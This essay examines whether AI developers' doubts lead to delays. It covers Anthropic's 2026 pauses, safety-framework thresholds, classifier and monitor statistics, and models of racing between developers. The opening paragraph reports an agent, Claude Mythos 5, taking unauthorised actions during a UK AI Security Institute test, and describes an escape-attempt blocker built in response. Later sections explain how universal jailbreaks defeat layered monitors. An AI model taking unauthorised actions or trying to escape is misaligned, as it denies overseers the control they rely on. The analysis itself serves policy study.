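In the same period, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic built a system that blocks anything resembling an escape attempt, stops the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The summer's incidents can't explain why Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, because that move started in April.

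Later in September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, called the two companies' pauses "a good first step" but told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The pseudonymous commentator Roon was pleased by the pauses and added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

### Anthropic's decision in November

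Amodei says Anthropic did this two months later. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. He wrote that the delay was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had happened. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

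The same essay described a second decision, which is easy to confuse with the first. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, weren't good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens by describing the six weeks as a delay to a release, but they apply to a model that Anthropic hasn't begun to train, so it can't be close to release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the pause in releases, which has no fixed end.

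Amodei also said that Anthropic had earlier limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, as an experiment, the company will now wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable ones.

The pause in releases is the easiest of these steps to defend as an example of acting on doubt. Anthropic found that its filters fell short of its standard and withheld the product while it worked on them. The delay to pretraining is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know what would satisfy the company by January.

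In recent months, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. That could be a big change, since Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated in March that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Moving people from training models to protecting them also slows training a little, even after the six weeks are over.

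Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). At that pace, six weeks of progress now would equal about 12 weeks of the previous year's. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and Lifland models the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

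Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. After the announcement, its shares opened roughly 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. If the delay had hurt the company's prospects, the price should have fallen. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or liked the idea of a careful company. They had also heard rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, which would suggest a very capable model. We can't tell from one day's trading which of these explains the rise.

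### Delays that had nothing to do with doubt

Companies postpone models for many reasons, so a delay is a sign of caution only if the reason was safety. OpenAI twice postponed the model whose weights it published in August 2025, but only the second postponement was about safety. When it announced the first, in June, Altman said that the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time.

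Product faults and computing shortages cause some delays. In 2025 Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. OpenAI first released GPT-4.5 only to its highest-paying subscribers, and Altman explained that the company had run out of chips.

Governments also delay releases. In June 2023 Google postponed the launch of its chatbot Bard in the European Union after Ireland's data protection regulator said the company hadn't given it enough information about privacy. Bard had been available elsewhere for months, so the delay doesn't show whether Google itself had doubts.

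The American government has become more involved in AI releases since Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, so it is harder to tell whether developers in recent cases held back by choice. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026, a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That suggests OpenAI made the decision itself, though a company that expects the government to object may well slow a release before being asked.

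A company can also have more than one reason to withhold a model. If it is short of chips, it has little to lose by keeping a large new model from the public, and calling the model too dangerous sounds better than admitting the shortage. To tell how much caution mattered, outsiders would need to know whether the company had enough chips to sell the model, which AI companies seldom disclose.

### Is the doubt marketing?

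Critics have accused AI companies of voicing fears about their products to advertise them since at least GPT-2, when some researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that warns its model is too good at hacking is also telling customers and investors that the model is very good. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement.

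In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Sceptics could add that in February Anthropic had rolled back its earlier promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

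Delaying a release requires more sacrifice than voicing doubt. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but the losses from a delay can be evidence of sincerity even if nobody trusts the speaker.

Suppose a delay costs a company $500 million in lost sales and gives it a better reputation worth $300 million. A company that cared only about profit wouldn't delay, so one that does presumably values the reduction in risk at $200 million or more. But if the reputation is worth $700 million, a company that cared only about profit would delay too, and we could learn very little about a company's motives from the delay. Anthropic's share price makes this second case at least possible. It seems less likely for OpenAI's second pause, which reminded people that the first repairs had failed.

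The November delay might also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about it, one person asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a sham, somebody inside would probably reveal it. That is not a very safe assumption about the industry after the dismissals at OpenAI, but evaluators from METR and other organisations now work inside Anthropic and might be able to check whether the delay was real.

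Mowshowitz, who follows the companies closely, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions. This fits the cases here better than the view that the doubt is all marketing or the view that none of it is.

If Anthropic secures its weights to please investors, they are still just as hard to steal. The motive therefore matters less for safety than for predicting what the company will do later, when caution may no longer be popular with investors.

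Voicing doubt may also make people feel free to carry on. Psychologists call a similar effect moral licensing. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found in 2001 that people who had just been given a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited a man better. Later studies have found smaller effects on average than the early ones, and nobody has tested the idea on AI executives. Still, a leader who has warned the Senate about AI might feel that he has done part of his duty and return to work with a clearer conscience. Musk sounded rather like this at the launch of Grok 4, when he said that he had more or less reconciled himself to the possibility of a bad outcome.

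### Why the cases can't settle it

We can't tell from eight decisions how much difference a leader's doubt makes. Five of the companies' leaders have made their views clear, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for seven of the decisions in the table. There is also no control group. To know whether Musk's fears affected Grok 4, we would have to see the same company launch the same model under a leader who wasn't afraid.

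Doubt and delay may also have a common cause. Altman's talk of pacing and OpenAI's first pause both came after the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack could have produced both. The companies with the most capable models also have more to warn about and more reason to hold back a release. Meta's leaders may have sounded relaxed and published weights freely partly because their models were weaker.

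Many decisions never become public, so the record probably leaves out some of the most careless and some of the most careful. Companies like to announce the delays that make them look responsible, but they have no reason to announce that an engineer asked for another month and got a week. They may also drop a dangerous project without telling anyone. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only after it had happened.

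In most of the cases we can see, a company held back for a specific reason, such as a test result, an attack, a weak filter or a step it couldn't reverse. The November delay to pretraining is a partial exception.

### What large companies put in writing

Researchers have a much larger sample of companies' words than of their decisions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, looking for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. They took all of the 100 largest and a random 100 from the next 900. To estimate a figure for the top 1,000, they counted each company in the second group nine times. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all, and the overall estimate implies that 65 of the random 100 didn't either:

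(32 + 9 × 65) / 1,000 ≈ 62%

The true figure is probably between 54% and 70%. Most of these companies use AI but don't develop it, and a mining company may leave AI out of its annual report because it has little to report.

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies build general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged that it might be misaligned. None of the 100 companies acknowledged the danger that developers will race each other at the expense of safety, though AI leaders often talk about it.

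The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose leaders have voiced the most doubt, because neither was publicly traded when the researchers drew it up in December 2025. We therefore can't use the study to check whether those companies' documents match their leaders' speeches. The study also excludes anything companies published after the researchers finished collecting documents in February, except for additions that a few companies sent in later.

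Companies that don't acknowledge AI risks may still act on them. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported taking some step against AI risks, slightly more than the 68 that acknowledged any particular risk. Most didn't say which risk a step was meant to address, so outsiders can't judge whether it would work. Some companies may also name a risk but do nothing about it.

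Companies might behave differently if they had to put their doubts in writing. Saeri and colleagues cite research on Britain's decision to make listed companies report greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European ones. Emissions are much easier to measure than the chance that a model will escape from a test, so a disclosure rule might achieve less with AI. But investors and regulators could at least compare what a company said it feared with what it later released.

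## Do companies' written safety rules turn doubt into restraint?

Written rules have led AI companies to add safeguards when they were unsure of a model, but seldom to delay it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added protections before releasing a product that they thought might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Their promises to pause have not lasted as well. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one company stopped while others carried on.

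### From a test result to a decision

A frontier safety framework is a company's set of if-then rules for dangerous capabilities. The company names the capabilities, tests its models for them, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold. It also names the people who judge whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development.

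OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the laboratory work itself through connected equipment. Under its rules, OpenAI cannot release a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

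Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave much to the judgment of whoever decides. At OpenAI, a committee of staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can overrule. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided together and told the board before a release. Naming the decision-makers makes it clear who is responsible. But a chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, so these rules don't fully prevent people with a launch date to meet from judging doubts about the launch.

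### When a company can't rule out the danger

Test results are often unclear, so a framework needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. Boisjoly wanted the same burden of proof before the Challenger launch.

The rule makes good sense when safeguards are cheap. Say that a dangerous model without safeguards would do $1 billion of damage, and that safeguards costing $20 million would prevent all of it. The company should add them if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%:

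20 / 1,000 = 0.02

If the only safeguard were a delay costing $500 million, the chance of danger would have to be above 50% to justify it. A company that can't rule out a danger therefore has a much stronger reason to install a filter than to stop.

Anthropic first applied its rule in this way to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The company calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, and all its earlier models had used the second level, ASL-2. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by attackers without a state's resources. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

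In one test, described in the report Anthropic published with the model, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the model multiplied scores by 2.8 or less, and significant at 5 or more. The result was on the acceptable side, but each average had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3:

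(63 − 13) / (25 + 13) ≈ 1.3

(63 + 13) / (25 − 13) ≈ 6.3

Jared Kaplan, then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that when the company was unsure, "we want to bias towards caution" (quoted in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them if the model didn't.

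There is no sign that this doubt delayed the release. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing after it launched its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was below the threshold but improving at related tasks. The rule may even have brought the release forward, because Anthropic could add the safeguards and launch instead of waiting for more tests to settle the question.

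OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites, run code and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it High as a precaution. In June it had warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach that level, so it too had time to prepare. It announced no safety delay.

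### What the safeguards could stop

Anthropic's main new defence against misuse was a set of classifiers that could block both people's requests and Claude's answers. Their main purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's defences on almost any dangerous question.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had tested such classifiers on an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results as *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. Of 10,000 computer-written attacks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised the cost of running the model by almost 24%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Four of the 339 participants got past every stage, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

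Anthropic was vaguer about Opus 4 itself. It expected the classifiers to reduce jailbreaks "substantially" while requiring a "moderate" amount of extra computing. It said that testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks and that it knew how to fix them. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

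Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Weights are very large, so a slow connection gives security staff time to notice a theft. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte of weights at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary.

OpenAI was more specific about ChatGPT Agent. One program scanned every conversation and caught 96% of those about risky biology in a test. A slower model then read the flagged conversations, and caught 84% of the dangerous ones in a deliberately difficult set. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would catch about 81%:

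0.96 × 0.84 ≈ 0.81

Monitors that miss one dangerous request in five can still make it hard to build a weapon, because doing so takes many steps. Someone who needed ten dangerous answers would have about a one in 10 million chance of getting them all past the monitors if each attempt were independent. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because wording that works once will probably work ten times. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent before its launch, and OpenAI used them to strengthen its defences.

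These tests show that both companies' doubts produced real protections. Nobody knows how much the protections lowered the chance of an attack, because such attacks are too rare for useful statistics and the number of people who would have tried one is unknown.

### How the promise to pause changed

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) made a stronger promise to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to make them safe. It also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause. It said that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, and that it would loosen the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe.

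OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, was also strict. By 2026 both companies had made more room for competition.

| Rules | When the company would stop | If competitors were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Whenever its models outgrew its safeguards | It would keep its own standard, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | If a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security and the security wasn't ready | It might lower its required safeguards |
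| Anthropic, July 2026 | For very capable models, if it had a clear lead or all its close competitors had strong safeguards | It promises no pause, but may choose one |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | It would not release a model whose risk was still High after safeguards, or go on developing one whose risk was still Critical | No allowance |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It would not release a High model without sufficient safeguards, and would halt development at Critical until it had defined adequate ones | It might relax its requirements |

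Anthropic made two of its smaller policy changes shortly before it released Opus 4. In March 2025, it dropped a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 tests before training a model that needed ASL-3, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Then on 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights.

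Anthropic justified the second change by saying that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The argument about likelihood is reasonable, but one thief could give an unguarded copy to any number of people. Outsiders also can't tell whether the change spared Anthropic a delay, because they don't know whether it would have met the old standard in time.

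OpenAI's 2025 revision set more conditions for relaxing its requirements because of a competitor. The company promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The revision removed persuasion from the dangers that could block a release, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself.

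OpenAI's training pause over Astra in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence that a written safety rule can lead a company to stop, though the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI another reason to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so a careful company that stopped alone could lose its ability to do safety research and let careless ones set the pace (Anthropic, 2026). The company also admitted that its thresholds had been much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available.

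Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its own uncertainty weakened the case for action, and American politics had turned towards competition. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security that would protect against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

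These reasons describe a real difficulty. When a company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but knows how to build the safeguards, it can add them and release the model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. If nobody knows how to build the safeguards, the same rule requires the company to stop, perhaps for years. Anthropic removed its general promise before it reached that point.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) now separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers protect such models even against well-funded attackers, which would probably require security one level below what RAND called impossible. For its own models, it promises protections that are at least as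 strong as ASL-3 and cover more kinds of misuse, and it also promises to advise policymakers. In 2025 it had expected a similar threshold to require ASL-4.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that its model is safe. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of two competitors, one careful and one careless. Neither promise applies, because the lead is too short for the first and the careless competitor can't make the safety case required for the second. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

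Anthropic now needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees its mission, if it goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still decide. The company must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and admit when it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

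According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely see the revision as a broken promise, and some have concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worth nothing. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, also describes the original pause as a commitment, so the critics had grounds to read it as one. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy, but people valued the promise because they expected Anthropic to keep it even when that became expensive.

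### The grades in summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found the same retreat at other companies. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Five companies answered its questionnaire: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

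| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger. It said some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could measure, and noted that OpenAI's leaders could override its safety committee.

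Anthropic still came first for its framework despite the revision. The grade covers how a company identifies, analyses and manages risks as well as whether it will pause, and some competitors had no framework.

The grades depend partly on the graders' priorities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members are prominent in warning about advanced AI. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. But anyone can check the finding about pauses against the companies' documents, which support it for Anthropic and OpenAI.

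Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also dangerous. That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks, since Meta had published both weights and a framework. Anthropic had in effect answered the charge about pausing when it explained its revision in February.

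### Can a company bind itself?

The best defence of flexible rules is that companies write them before they understand what they are regulating. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and then changed the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had made its teams put frequent testing ahead of good testing, though the change can look like moving a deadline after missing it. Anthropic also keeps a public record of its changes and of the requirements it failed to meet, which makes the changes easier to judge (Anthropic, 2026).

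Strict rules can also tempt a company to cheat. Anthropic says it could have kept its old promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. By changing the promise openly, it at least let outsiders know they could no longer rely on the old one.

Flexible rules work less well when the evidence becomes a matter of opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another threshold, the ability to fully replace one of its junior researchers. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model, much like the one the rule would have required, but did not treat the threshold as crossed. In this case the doubt led to more disclosure and left the decision with the company.

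A rule that a company can rewrite still has some force, because rewriting it takes work and damages trust. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first one. But a company will keep such a rule only while following it is less of a burden than changing it. Consistent with this, the companies kept the rules that required filters and security, and weakened the ones that might have required a long pause.

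A safety rule will hold against a developer's interests only if someone else can enforce it. Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy gives the trust no veto. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer can still amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets these legal requirements through a separate document, so its wider promises about pausing remain voluntary.

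## If a doubtful developer waits, does someone else go ahead?

When several companies have similar models, if one waits, another will often go ahead. In 2022, Google and Anthropic kept their chatbots mostly in-house, while OpenAI released ChatGPT. Waiting can still be worthwhile, because rivals may take months to catch up and some may decide to wait too.

### The most optimistic company decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when any one of several parties can act without the others' agreement. Each party judges whether the act would be good for everyone, and each makes some error. If the act is harmful, the party that most overrates it may go ahead, however many others decide against it. In 1859, for example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a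 landowner, released some because he thought a few would be harmless, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose five AI developers are each considering a release whose true value to the world is −1, on a scale where anything above 0 is worth doing. None of them knows the true value. Each makes an estimate with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within one point of the truth. A developer wrongly approves the release if its error is above +1, which has a 16% chance of happening. The chance that at least one of the five approves is much higher:

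1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

The developers in this example aren't greedy or reckless, and they underrate the release as often as they overrate it. But if one developer underrates it, that error has no effect, because another can still go ahead.

The same assumptions give very different results for other ways of deciding:

| How the five developers decide | Chance of the harmful release |
|---|---|
| Each releases if its own estimate is above 0 | 58% |
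| One never releases, and the others decide as before | 50% |
| One demands an estimate above +1, and the others decide as before | 51% |
| All five demand an estimate above +1 | 11% |
| All five vote and obey the majority | 3% |
| All five share their estimates and go by the average | 1% |

One developer that doubts itself too much to ever release anything lowers the risk by only eight percentage points, while a milder doubt shared by all five developers lowers it by 47. The shared doubt would also rarely block a good release here. If the release were really worth +1, there would still be a 97% chance that at least one developer's estimate passed the stricter test.

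Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high developers should set their threshold for release if they can't communicate. When the true values of possible releases vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and about 1 for four. The reasoning is that a developer's approval matters only if all the others have decided against the release, so each developer should ask what it would believe if it learned that it was the only one in favour.

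The figures depend above all on the developers' errors being independent. AI developers read the same papers, use similar tests and hire each other's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If all five made exactly the same error, they would either all approve the harmful release or all reject it. The chance of release would then be only 16%, but one developer's refusal, a vote or an average wouldn't lower it. Requiring an estimate above +1 would still cut the chance to 2%. Nobody has measured how closely the companies' errors match, so the real figure could lie anywhere between those for independent and identical errors.

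The example also assumes that one release does all the harm. That is about right for publishing a model's weights, but less so for launching a chatbot, because each company that launches one adds users and perhaps new faults. The developers in the example care only about the common good, while real companies also want sales. If the prospect of profit raised every estimate by half a point, the chance of a harmful release would rise from 58% to 84%.

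The curse also works in reverse, when any one party can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. Say a joint pause would be worth +1, but only if all five developers keep to it. Even if they all mean well, each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the pause harmful, so there is again a 58% chance that at least one breaks it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give more weight to the group, for example by talking, voting or following existing rules. They cite the biologists' moratorium of 1974 as a case of researchers agreeing to decide together. They also note that if only those able to act can vote, the vote leaves out people who doubted the project so much that they never developed the ability. Similarly, a vote among frontier AI developers would leave out everyone who decided not to become one.

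The main objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if we "backtest" their principle, it isn't clear that following it would have done good on balance. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War in 1971, when most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that acting alone has usually been for the best. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the successes better. The objection is convincing for people who stand up to powerful organisations, including staff who report dangers at AI companies, but less so for the companies themselves, since outsiders would bear much of the harm from a mistaken release.

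### When caution loses the race

Companies that want to win face a different problem. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The level of safety is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

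score = c − s

The winning team gets a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is one. When a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a level below s − 0.3. The rival will want to do this if its payoff from winning is better than its payoff from losing:

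s − 0.3 > s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s > 0.3/e, so the leader tempts the rival to overtake if its safety level goes above 0.3/e. If enmity is total (e = 1), the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. If e is 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe and still win.

If enmity is total and the leader raises its safety level to 0.6 anyway because of its doubts, the rival can win with a level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is still about 70%, so the leader's caution has only changed who wins. In this model, a cautious team loses the race when its lead is small compared with how much its rivals would hate to lose.

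According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The paper's more surprising result is that information can also raise the danger, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts corners. When enmity is total, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, two teams settle on a safety level of one half and five teams on one fifth. If everybody knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

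One remedy would be to give the losers part of the prize, so that they have less reason to overtake a developer that waits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a promise by AI companies to share any extraordinary profits.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger might not make everyone stop, because a company that holds back still suffers if a rival causes the catastrophe. Suppose launching first is worth $10 billion to a company, and there is a 10% chance that whoever launches first causes a disaster. If the company is certain that its rival will launch anyway, it faces that 10% chance whether it launches or not. Launching is then better by $9 billion on average (90% of $10 billion), however terrible the disaster would be.

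That conclusion depends heavily on the rival being certain to launch. If there is a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back, waiting lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 9%. The company should then wait if a disaster would cost it more than $900 billion, as one that killed everyone surely would. A developer that says a rival will launch regardless should therefore have good evidence for this.

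*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so it isn't in a country's own interest even if the potential gains look large. (AGI is AI that can do most of what people can.) Similarly, in the race model, each team has a reason to cut safety when the other does, and has more room to be careful when the other is more careful.

A developer may also justify racing on the grounds that it is more careful than its rivals, so a disaster is less likely if it wins. Several AI companies seem to believe this about themselves, but at most one can be the most careful. The others overestimate how careful they are compared with their rivals, which gives them a reason to hurry that looks responsible.

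### Three companies in 2022

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT. It announced the model in May 2021 but kept it mostly inside the company. In August 2022 it let a limited number of people try a restricted version. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had worked on LaMDA, grew frustrated with Google's caution, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. They left in 2021 and opened their own chatbot service, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022.

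Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It then began offering Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. *The Atlantic* later reported that the company had hurried partly because of rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. That December, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, a week later.

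These events resemble the unilateralist's curse, because two companies' restraint didn't keep chatbots from the public once a third disagreed. They also suggest that one launch can quickly lead to others. If *The Atlantic* is right, Anthropic's restraint did little to reduce the pressure to race, because OpenAI reacted to what it thought Anthropic had built, much as a team in the race model reacts when it learns that a rival is close.

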